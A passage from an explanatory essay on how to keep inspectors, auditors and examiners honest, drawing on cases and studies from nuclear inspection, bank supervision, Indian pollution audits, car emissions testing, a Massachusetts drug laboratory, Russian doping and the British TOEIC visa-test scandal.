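The NRC's case for longer tours is reasonable, because an empty post is worse than an inspector who has stayed a little too long. But the case for any particular limit is weak. Callan credited the five-year rule with helping to keep inspectors objective, but gave no measurements. In 2025 the commissioners asked staff to assess how the changes affect recruitment and retention, and didn't mention objectivity. The agency could compare how many problems inspectors report in their second, fifth and ninth years at a plant, and how many more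 their successors find. Jin and Lee's restaurant study shows how to separate the effect of repeat visits from differences in strictness.

### Examiners with desks at the bank

American bank regulators have had a similar debate. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have kept teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. A large bank's trading and lending change quickly, and an examiner on site can question staff and follow up a doubtful answer the same day. Critics worry that examiners who spend every day at a bank come to see its problems as its managers do. They would prefer examiners to work from the regulator's offices and visit banks when necessary.

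Daily contact with a bank is only part of the problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report criticised supervisors for deferring too much to banks and described a culture in which staff were reluctant to challenge their superiors. Assigning these examiners to a different bank would leave them under the same superiors.

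Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and she secretly recorded some of their meetings. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. If her account is right, a newcomer noticed a problem that others had come to accept, but her superiors overruled her.

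### Schedules that bribers can read

A fixed timetable lets a corrupt driving school book its customers for the weeks when a friendly examiner is on duty. Everyone also knows when the examiner will leave, but bribery can persist even with a known end date. The fixed pairs in Abbink's experiment knew that the game would end after 30 rounds, yet officials still made corrupt decisions in 43 per cent of them. In theory, a known end date should prevent bribery altogether, because the examiner has no reason to return a favour at the last meeting, so the school won't pay then. That removes the reason to cooperate at the meeting before, and so on back to the first, but people rarely reason that far ahead.

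A predictable return is worse. If the examiner in the first example missed two meetings and then came back for good, her future dealings would still be worth 729, far more than the 200 she could gain by cheating the school. China lets audit partners return to a client after a two-year cooling-off period. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Partners were also more likely to return when the client had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. This may be because some companies found the replacement too strict and wanted their old partner back.

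Drawing names at random and announcing them late makes both tricks harder, but an agency needs enough qualified people to draw from. Only a few examiners may be able to test a crane operator or inspect a particular kind of reactor, and they may all know one another. Borrowing examiners from another region enlarges the pool but requires travel. If the agency can't do this, it can leave the specialist in place and have an outsider repeat a sample of the work.

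### When the boss draws up the rota

Customs services in several countries regularly move officers between offices, which U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, calls geographic rotation. This can separate officers from the local importers who bribe them, but it also gives power to whoever decides the postings. A corrupt manager can sell a year at a busy border crossing, and the officer who buys it has to take more in bribes than he paid for the post before he moves on. A manager who rotates officers every year instead of every five years can sell the same post five times as often.

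A manager can also use transfers to punish an honest examiner, by sending her to a remote office for refusing bribes or moving her just as she begins to notice a pattern. The agency should therefore have someone outside the local chain of command assign examiners, and record who requested each transfer and why.

Rotating examiners within a corrupt unit achieves very little. To break up the Massachusetts scheme, the State Police would have had to bring in examiners from another unit and rotate the sergeant as well.

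## Who should own, choose and pay the tester?

Rotating examiners does little good if the client can reject a new examiner and hire a more lenient one. A tester has a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe, when clients choose the tester, pay the fee and can go elsewhere next year.

The pressure can also reach staff who gain nothing themselves. In New York State, private garages carry out the compulsory emissions tests on cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports that garages pay their inspectors almost entirely by the hour and that undercover operations have seldom found inspectors taking bribes. Yet inspectors who move to another garage soon pass cars at the new garage's usual rate, so the garage seems to decide how lenient they are.

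### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The smaller factories hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off a firm for false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

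Many audits sold for less than a proper audit cost. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that they found eligible for these audits. They chose 233 at random for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

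- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks, but the visits were unannounced.
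- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

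| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit, net | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. Auditors under the old system reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They did this even for some very clean factories, perhaps because inventing a figure cost less than measuring one.

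The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Using standard deviations makes it possible to average different pollutants. For scale, one common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre at factories that did not send their waste water elsewhere for further treatment, more than six times the limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, or 22 per cent.

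Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Honest testing changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on the result. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

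The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very dirty factories raised the average for the group under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings almost halves the estimated effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the factories had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the results, because every factory in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each part separately. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but something else may have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had their own effect, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately soon after one of their clients had a back-check.

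Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could take the higher pay and carry on as before. Back-checks alone would leave lenient auditors with the most clients. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

The study also leaves open who would pay for a permanent system. The central pool held money raised for the study, so nobody had to persuade factories to contribute. About 30% of factories filed no audit report in a given year under either system, and some of them may have had the most to hide. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer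 than two years.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a candidate offers an examiner $500 for a false pass, and the agency retests 5 per cent of candidates. To deter the examiner, the loss from being caught must exceed $10,000:

$500 ÷ 0.05 = $10,000

If the agency retested 20 per cent, as in Gujarat, a loss of just over $2,500 would be enough. This assumes that every retest exposes the false pass. If an unqualified driver has an even chance of passing the retest honestly, a 5 per cent retest rate gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of discovery, and the loss must exceed $20,000.

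Acting promptly against an examiner who sells many false passes can matter as much as imposing a large fine. If she gains $500 from each pass, has a 5 per cent chance of being caught for each, and loses $12,000 if caught, selling one is unprofitable because she expects to lose $600. Selling twenty brings in $10,000 if the agency waits until the end of the year to act. If it then punishes her only once, she has a 64 per cent chance of being caught and expects to lose about $7,700, so selling them is profitable. If the agency instead dismisses her as soon as a retest exposes her, she expects to collect only about $6,400 before she is caught or finishes, which is less than her expected loss.

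Few examiners could pay a $10,000 fine, but losing a good job can cost as much. An examiner who earns $5,000 a year more than she could elsewhere loses $10,000 over two years if she is fired. But higher pay deters corruption only if she might be caught. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

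The same calculation applies when the reward is a client's future business. If a laboratory makes a profit of $2,000 a year from one manufacturer and expects to keep it as a client for five more years, honestly failing its product would put $10,000 at risk. With a 5 per cent chance of a repeat test, the penalty for a false pass would then have to exceed $200,000. Random assignment removes this reward because the manufacturer no longer decides whether the laboratory is hired again, so a much smaller penalty could be enough.

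### Drivers who shop for a pass

In car emissions testing, for example, the clients are drivers who care about passing and very little about accuracy, because they want to keep using their cars and the pollution mostly harms other people.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the test fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by cutting it. They earned much more from repairs and servicing. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed more than $2,200 of work a year, about half of which might be gross profit. Owners were 11 per cent less likely to return to a garage the next year if it had failed their car.

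On average, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so that is roughly one failing car in 80 that would now pass. The effect is small, but several comparisons suggest that it came from competition for customers:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a university, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
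- The effect was almost entirely among older cars, whose computer records were easier to manipulate.
- New garages, which had the fewest regular customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

New York also had its own inspectors, who carried out nearly 7,000 open and covert audits of garages in 2010. Based on those audits and customer complaints, the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but drivers could still find lenient garages.

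A stricter legal limit may achieve less than it seems to if inspectors can adjust the results. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing immediately passed.

Competition had a much larger effect in Chile. The government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each town or district, and it sometimes adds one. In the working paper *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied more than 15 million inspections of older cars. After a new competitor opened, the share of cars that passed the emissions test at existing stations rose by about 5 percentage points, from 90 per cent, so these stations failed about half as many cars as before. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor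 opened, which suggests that stations were already building a reputation for easy passes.

The increase was largest where a single company had previously held a monopoly. Barahona and colleagues argue that this explains the small effects in American studies, because most American garages already had many competitors. That seems right. Nearly half of the New York garages had no competitor within 0.2 miles, but their customers could easily drive another mile, so few of these garages were monopolies.

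Air pollution measured at monitoring stations in Chile also rose by about 20 per cent in markets with a new competitor. That is surprisingly large, given that only about one extra older car in 20 passed. Failing cars can be much dirtier than the rest, which could explain part of the increase. But the government mostly added competitors where the number of cars was growing, which could also have raised pollution, so the evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on pass rates.

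### Bribes at the testing centre

Customers in Mexico City paid directly for passes on emissions tests. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2012) studied the tests of 1.6 million vehicles in 2003. Computers recorded the emissions automatically, so a technician could not type in a better figure, but he could enter a dirty car's registration details and then measure the exhaust of a cleaner "donor" car.

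Oliva detected this by comparing consecutive test results. Two different cars tested in a row should usually produce different readings, after allowing for their age, make and engine. If several cars in a row produce nearly identical readings for every gas, the technician may have tested the same car each time. By this measure, 63 of the city's 80 testing centres were cheating.

She then estimated how often each kind of car should pass, based on the centres with little sign of cheating, and compared those estimates with the actual results. At least 9.6 per cent of owners of old cars had paid a bribe, typically about $20, when the test cost $16. The true share may be higher, because some cheating at the apparently honest centres could have gone undetected. Oliva gave the same percentage in the version published in 2015.

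The centres had to have cameras and government-approved equipment, and officials inspected them unannounced. The inspections checked that the machines worked, but staff could still test the wrong car on a working machine. The problem apparently continued for years. In June 2016, three months after the area's first air quality alert in 13 years, the Mexican government announced new measures against corruption at the centres, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016).

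Stopping the bribes would not necessarily have been worth the cost. Oliva estimated that eliminating cheating and making repeat tests more expensive would prevent 1,443 tons of pollution, with a benefit of about $1.5 million from fewer deaths, but car owners would pay about $3.7 million more. Even an honest test can waste money if the requirement is poorly designed, so an agency should also ask whether the test is a good way to reduce the harm.

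### Who owns the laboratory?

A tester's owner can influence its results even if the client cannot choose the tester. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phones, routers and other radio equipment to be tested before sale, usually at a laboratory that the manufacturer chooses and pays. In May 2025 it adopted rules barring laboratories and certification bodies controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China, Russia and Iran, or by certain companies the US government considers a security risk. A stake of 10 per cent is enough for a ban, and laboratories and certification bodies must disclose stakes of 5 per cent or more.

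In September 2025 the FCC began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. It had also asked for comments on extending the ban to all laboratories under an adversary's jurisdiction. A privately owned laboratory in Shenzhen has to obey Chinese law, so its list of shareholders doesn't show everyone who can put pressure on it. But by the FCC's estimate, laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of the electronics bound for the United States, so a ban based on location would require manufacturers to find a lot of new testing capacity.

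The FCC's tests mainly cover radio interference and exposure to radio waves, so an honest laboratory could pass a router that contains spying software. The ownership rules address pressure from a hostile government, but they still let the manufacturer choose and pay the laboratory, so they don't address a US laboratory's fear of losing its biggest customer.

A publicly owned tester doesn't need to attract customers. Barahona and colleagues cite earlier research in California, where state officials rejected cars at more than twice the rate that private firms did. But government testers can be corrupt for other reasons. The state troopers in Massachusetts, for example, passed friends and colleagues.

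### Why clients usually pay

Having clients pay the tester has advantages. The people who benefit from a certificate pay for it, and a laboratory can hire more staff when demand grows without waiting for a government budget. Clients can go to whichever tester is free soonest, whereas a single public agency may leave them in a queue, as with British driving tests. Clients can also pick a tester who understands an unusual product, and drop one who is slow or careless.

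In Chile, inspections became 26 per cent faster after a new competitor arrived, but faster inspections may just be less careful. The researchers found no evidence that competition improved other aspects of service, such as cleanliness or inspection lane closures.

Having the client pay the tester works best when the client wants an accurate answer. A factory that sends its own steel to a laboratory before building a crane has good reason to want to know about any cracks. Reputation can also help if the people who rely on a certificate can tell good testers from bad ones. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors were paid more even in Gujarat, but this wasn't enough to keep most reports honest.

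Choosing the tester and paying the fee are separate powers, and the power to choose seems more dangerous. A client who pays a fixed fee into a pool has little influence over an auditor whom someone else selects. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving one company the right to inspect all the cars in an area. Companies would compete for that right in a public tender, as they already do in Chile, but drivers would then have no other company to choose. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have systems of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

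### When someone else assigns the tester

An official who assigns testers can take bribes for his decisions, just as a manager who draws up a rota can. Drawing testers at random in front of witnesses, and keeping a permanent record of the draw, makes this harder. But the central body may also have its own reasons to favour passing results, for example if it belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry being tested.

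The body also has to set the fee. If the fee is too low, testers may skip measurements, and if it is too high, clients pay too much. A flat fee can be too low for some factories and too high for others, because some cost much more to audit. The body may also assign a tester to a product he barely understands, or move him just after he has learned it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for work such as financial audits, where learning a client's books is expensive.

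Some clients, such as drivers who have moved house, have good reasons to want a different tester. Barahona and colleagues propose letting drivers trade their assigned stations or pay a tax to switch. In their model, trading works as well as a monopoly if it costs nothing to arrange. The tax always does worse, but it would at least make it expensive to switch for an easy pass.

A client who can't go elsewhere is also more exposed to extortion. An auditor assigned to a clean factory could threaten to report it as dirty unless the owner pays him. The owner could hire someone else under the old system in Gujarat, but under assignment he needs a way to demand a prompt repeat test from a body the auditor doesn't control. The agency should back-check fails as well as passes, because an auditor who extorts money will fail clean factories whose owners refuse to pay.

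## What can records and statistics prove after a test?

Nobody can rerun an exam that a candidate sat three years ago, so an investigator has to work from the records the test centre kept and from patterns in the results. This differs from a factory's pollution reading, which a regulator can check by measuring the smoke again.

### What a useful audit trail contains

To let an outsider reconstruct an exam or a laboratory test, an audit trail needs five kinds of record.

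| Record | What to keep | Fraud it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The photograph taken on the day, the document number and the name of whoever compared them | A stand-in |
| Times | Start, finish and time per question, from a clock the examiner can't set | A test that never took place |
| Actions | Every answer, changed answer and overruled warning | A proctor who corrects answers or admits an impostor |
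| Custody | Every handover of a paper, sample or file, signed by both people | A swapped or missing sample |
| Changes to results | The old mark, the new mark, who changed it, when and why | A clerk who turns a fail into a pass |

The records also have to be linked to one another. A recording of a speaking test is weak evidence if the file lacks the date, place and candidate's number, because someone could have attached it to the wrong name.

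### Making later edits visible

In an ordinary database, someone with the right password can change an old entry without leaving a trace. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, there is no practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

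In a chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints in the example below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, candidate 311 arrives | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:40, candidate 311 scores 58, fail | 7c1e | a90b |
| 3 | 10:55, candidate 312 scores 74, pass | a90b | 3f52 |

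Suppose a clerk later changes candidate 311's result to 71 and a pass. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes, say, d416, but entry 3 still contains a90b, so anyone who checks the log will see the mismatch. The clerk can change entry 3 to match, but that changes its fingerprint, so entry 4 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A clerk who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later one in seconds. The exam body should send the newest fingerprint to an outside organisation every evening. The fingerprint tells the organisation nothing about the candidates, and the clerk can't alter that copy. This also prevents the clerk from deleting the end of the log unnoticed.

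Hash chaining can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody logged. If an examiner records a pass for a driving test that never took place, the chain will protect the false pass against later editing. Detecting either problem requires separate evidence, such as a video or a repeat test.

### A chemist who skipped the tests

Annie Dookhan was a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory that identified suspected drugs for criminal cases. She admitted tampering with evidence and testing only a fraction of the samples she claimed to, according to Law Officer's *Report finds multiple problems in Massachusetts drug lab*. She identified many of the untested samples by sight. When a second test contradicted her, she sometimes added a drug to the sample to make the results match.

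The laboratory's rules required a second chemist to confirm each result on a separate machine. But Dookhan handled the samples first, so an honest colleague could correctly find cocaine that she had added. The laboratory's quality control, for which Dookhan was one of the reviewers, focused on whether the equipment worked and largely ignored the quality of the chemists' work, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014).

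Dookhan was eventually caught through a custody record. In June 2011 she removed samples from the evidence safe without signing them out, and she filled in the logbook after colleagues noticed. An inquiry by the Massachusetts Department of Public Health found improper paperwork in 90 cases, and she resigned in March 2012. A wider investigation that summer uncovered the faked tests, and the governor closed the laboratory on 30 August. Dookhan pleaded guilty and was sentenced to up to five years in prison. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions because of her misconduct, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General.

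There had been earlier warnings. According to GBH's *Report Dookhan sole bad actor in drug lab scandal* (2014), Dookhan reported far more tests than her colleagues, who repeatedly complained about her, but supervisors told them her actions were not their concern. The custody breach was harder to dismiss because it left gaps in the written records, though the laboratory's directors still played it down.

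### Samples that look like ordinary cases

In an ordinary proficiency test, a laboratory receives a sample whose contents the organiser knows. The analyst knows that it is a test, so even someone who usually skips the work will do it properly. A blind proficiency sample is disguised as a real case, with an invented suspect and a police file number, so the analyst can't tell that it is a test.

Most of the white powder that police sent in as cocaine presumably was cocaine, so many of Dookhan's guesses would have been right. A blind sample of real cocaine would therefore have revealed little, but a harmless powder in the same packaging could have exposed her.

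Suppose that she skipped the test for four samples in five and called every untested white powder cocaine. Each harmless decoy would then have had an 80 per cent chance of getting a false result, and five decoys would almost certainly have produced at least one:

1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

The decoys would also have exposed any doctoring, because the organiser would have known that the powder contained no cocaine when it arrived. But someone outside the laboratory would need to receive the results, because managers who ignored complaints from their own chemists might also have explained away a failed blind test.

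### Sealed bottles in Sochi, deleted files in Moscow

Dookhan acted alone, but the Russian doping scheme included the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, and had the state's support. During the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed Russian athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles. The conspirators replaced the contents with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier, then returned the bottles before morning.

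The custody paperwork stayed in order, because every numbered bottle was back where it should have been. Rodchenkov exposed the scheme himself in 2016, after fleeing to the United States. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor working for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), then looked for physical evidence. His investigation found scratches inside bottle caps, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce. Samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

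A second fraud involved the Moscow laboratory's database. A whistleblower gave WADA a copy in 2017, and WADA collected the official version from Moscow in January 2019. Investigators compared the two and found that hundreds of suspicious results were missing from the official version. Someone had also deleted or altered the underlying files and planted messages to make it look as if Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes.

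The whistleblower's copy proved that someone had changed the database, as a fingerprint held by an outsider would have. It also preserved the missing results, so it showed which athletes' results had gone, which a fingerprint alone could not have done.

Blind samples would probably not have exposed the Moscow scheme. According to McLaren, when the laboratory found a suspicious sample, it asked the sports ministry whether to protect the athlete. A blind sample under an unknown name would not have been protected, so the laboratory would have reported it correctly. To test for favouritism, the organiser would have had to make a sample appear to come from a Russian medal favourite, which would have been hard without help from someone in Russia.

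### Signs of cheating in the answers

Exam answers can reveal cheating even when the paperwork is in order. Investigators look for unusually similar answers from different candidates, answers given too quickly, many erasures and sudden gains in marks. For example, unusually fast times led to the investigation of the Yunnik test centre in Nigeria.

At Stratfield, an award-winning primary school in Connecticut, the company that marked a 1996 exam found that pupils' papers had up to five times as many erasures as those from other schools in the district. In 89 per cent of these erasures, a right answer had replaced a wrong one. The pupils scored significantly lower when they took another test (Jacob and Levitt, *Rotten Apples*, 2002).

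Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. A pupil who has filled in a whole column one row too low will erase many wrong answers and replace them with right ones. Fast candidates may know the subject well, and a class may improve because it has a good teacher. Candidates who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistakes.

Jacob and Levitt reduced this problem by combining two signs. They examined the answers of Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades from 1993 to 2000 and looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then rose very little or fell the next. A teacher who altered the answer sheets would produce this pattern, because the pupils had not learned anything extra.

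They also looked for four kinds of strange answers within a class:

- a block of consecutive questions on which many pupils gave identical answers
- answers that were too similar across the whole test
- a few questions on which the pupils agreed far more than on the rest
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Across most classes, strange answers had almost no connection with jumps in scores. But jumps were much more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated from this excess that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year, or about 200 classrooms. The method misses subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time. It also missed many moderate cases that the researchers simulated by altering answer sheets themselves.

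### Testing the suspects again

The head of Chicago's schools then invited the researchers to choose classrooms for a closely supervised retest in spring 2002. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report on 117 classrooms, 76 under suspicion and the rest for comparison. Staff from the school system's central office gave the pupils a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a school year.

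| Type of classroom | Average change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 points |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 points |
| Named in anonymous tips | −6.8 points |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | Slight rise |
| Chosen at random | −2.3 points (reading and maths combined) |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in less than a month. Staff had told pupils the retest would not count, so some may have tried less hard, but that should have lowered scores in the comparison classes too. The maths results were similar but less clear. Scores fell by more than 10 points in both groups with suspicious answers, and by 3.3 points in the classes with large gains and ordinary answers.

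The retest also cleared good teachers who would have been suspected of cheating under a rule based only on large gains. School officials began investigating 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the school system had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating.

Anonymous allegations and statistics identified different classrooms. Only four classes had allegations against them, and none looked suspicious enough to make the researchers' list. The fall in these four classes' reading scores suggests that at least some of the informants were right.

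### How eleven innocent pairs can look guilty

Suppose two candidates both got the same 20 questions wrong on a multiple-choice exam. Each question had three wrong options, all equally attractive, so two people working independently would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. They would be expected to match on about seven of the 20. This pair matched on at least 18. The probability of that is:

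(190 × 2² + 20 × 2 + 1) ÷ 3²⁰ = 801 ÷ 3,486,784,401 ≈ 2.3 in 10 million

The three terms in the brackets count the ways to match on exactly 18, 19 and 20 questions. The chance of innocence depends on how investigators found the pair, so it need not also be 2.3 in 10 million.

If a proctor saw one candidate copying from the other, and investigators compared only those two papers, the match is strong evidence. But if a computer compared 10,000 such candidates with one another, it would check about 50 million pairs, and about 11 would match this closely by chance. If ten other pairs really had copied, the computer would flag about 21 pairs, and about half of them would be innocent.

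If the exam body compared only neighbours, about 10,000 pairs, there would be only about one chance in 400 that even one innocent pair would match on 18 or more of the 20 answers. This requires a reliable seating plan, which is another reason to keep good records. The exam body could instead flag only pairs who matched on all 20, but it would then miss anyone who copied and changed one answer.

The calculation also depends heavily on the wrong options being equally attractive. If 60 per cent of people who got a question wrong chose one tempting option, and the rest split evenly between the other two, two independent candidates who both got it wrong would choose the same option 44 per cent of the time. The expected number of innocent pairs with 18 or more matches would rise from 11 to about 1,200. An exam body should use real answers to estimate how popular each option is before it calculates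 any odds.

### The British TOEIC affair

From 2011, most foreign students had to pass an approved English test to get a British visa. One approved test was TOEIC, which ETS set and outside test centres ran on its behalf. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, looked into suspiciously high numbers of top scores at some centres. It apparently accepted a report from ETS that the results were genuine, according to *DK and RK* (2022), a decision of the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals.

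In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast secret footage from two test centres. Candidates stood aside while better English speakers took their speaking tests, and an invigilator read out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. Customers paid £500 for a guaranteed pass, about three times the official fee, and the stand-ins earned £50 per exam.

ETS then used software to search the recordings of speaking tests taken since 2011 for the same voice under different names. Two trained listeners independently checked each match. ETS also looked at the overall pattern at each centre and reclassified some tests to fit it, so a candidate's result could depend partly on what other people there had done.

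The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives the results for tests taken in the UK.

| ETS's finding | Tests | Share | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: the same voice appeared under more than one name | 33,663 | 58% | Cancelled visas, refused pending applications and allowed no resit |
| Questionable: other signs of irregularity, such as many invalid tests at the centre | 22,476 | 39% | Left existing visas in place, but required a new test and an interview for an extension |
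| Cleared | 2,222 | 4% | Nothing |

The Home Office told people with invalid results to leave the country immediately. By the end of March 2019, at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left, though some may have done so for unrelated reasons. Most went voluntarily, but officials removed 2,468 by force and refused to let another 391 back in at the border.

### How many of the accused were innocent?

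Cheating was clearly widespread. At three Manchester colleges controlled by a criminal group, ETS found all 2,039 tests to be invalid or questionable, and evidence from inspections, computers and documents confirmed the fraud. By April 2019, courts had convicted 25 people of organising cheating at TOEIC centres. About 92 per cent of the speaking scores in the invalid group were those of fluent English speakers, compared with 28 per cent in the cleared group.

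Nobody knows how many of the accused were innocent. ETS had never used voice recognition on TOEIC before, and it ran no pilot or control group. Five civil servants visited ETS in 2014 to see the process, but none was an expert in the technology. The Home Office acted on the results for two years before it asked for an expert opinion.

An expert commissioned by the National Union of Students in 2015 thought the software could be wrong in up to 20 per cent of cases and the listeners in up to 30 per cent. But the Home Office's expert estimated in 2016 that far fewer than 1 per cent of people had been wrongly identified. He began with a 2 per cent error rate from a pilot on TOEFL, another ETS test, and argued that the listeners would have removed most of the remaining errors. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate the listeners were.

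The listeners had at least some doubt about 42 per cent of the software's matches. If the software was wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the listeners must have discarded many correct matches. Listeners that cautious would rarely confirm a false match, which supports the Home Office's expert. Alternatively, the software may have been much less accurate on TOEIC than on TOEFL. ETS could have settled this by adding recordings of people whose identity it had verified and counting how many the process wrongly flagged.

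The National Audit Office also found anomalies that the Home Office had not investigated. About 100 people with invalid results had speaking scores too low for a student visa, although an expert stand-in would be expected to score higher. ETS had listed some 6,000 people as UK nationals, apparently in error. The audio files no longer had their original time, date and location stamps, so experts on both sides said in 2016 that they could not be completely confident in the data.

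Accused students had trouble getting evidence to defend themselves. ETS did not release voice recordings at first, and it told one student that it had destroyed the exam data after two years. Some students who obtained a recording found someone else's voice on it. That could mean a stand-in had taken the test or that ETS had the wrong file, and without the original stamps it was hard to tell which. Another student's bank records placed him in London on the day the Home Office said he took a test in Leicester. Officials told him that he could still have used a stand-in.

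### What the courts decided

Until 2017, some of the accused could appeal only after leaving Britain. In December of that year, a court ruled that these appeals did not sufficiently protect the rights of the accused, who needed to be able to give evidence in person. By March 2019, tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals involving people with invalid or questionable test results, and the appellants had won about 40 per cent of those with a recorded winner.

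Many of these appeals succeeded on other grounds, such as the person having a British child. The Home Office analysed the reasons for only the first 385 appeals it lost. The tribunal found the person innocent of cheating in 17 per cent of them and found cheating unproven in another 57 per cent.

In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal held that the Home Office had enough evidence to require an answer from the accused. But it found "multiple frailties" in the evidence and decided that the Home Office had not proved that either person in the case had been dishonest.

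In *DK and RK*, the tribunal took a much more favourable view of the evidence. It found the evidence "amply sufficient" to prove cheating unless the accused person had a good answer, and dismissed both appeals. The Home Office still had to prove dishonesty, but only on the balance of probabilities, which meant showing that cheating was more likely than not. The Upper Tribunal supported this conclusion in *Varkey & Joseph* (2024). The judges considered a comparison with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to wrongful convictions of British branch managers, but found no evidence of similar faults at ETS.

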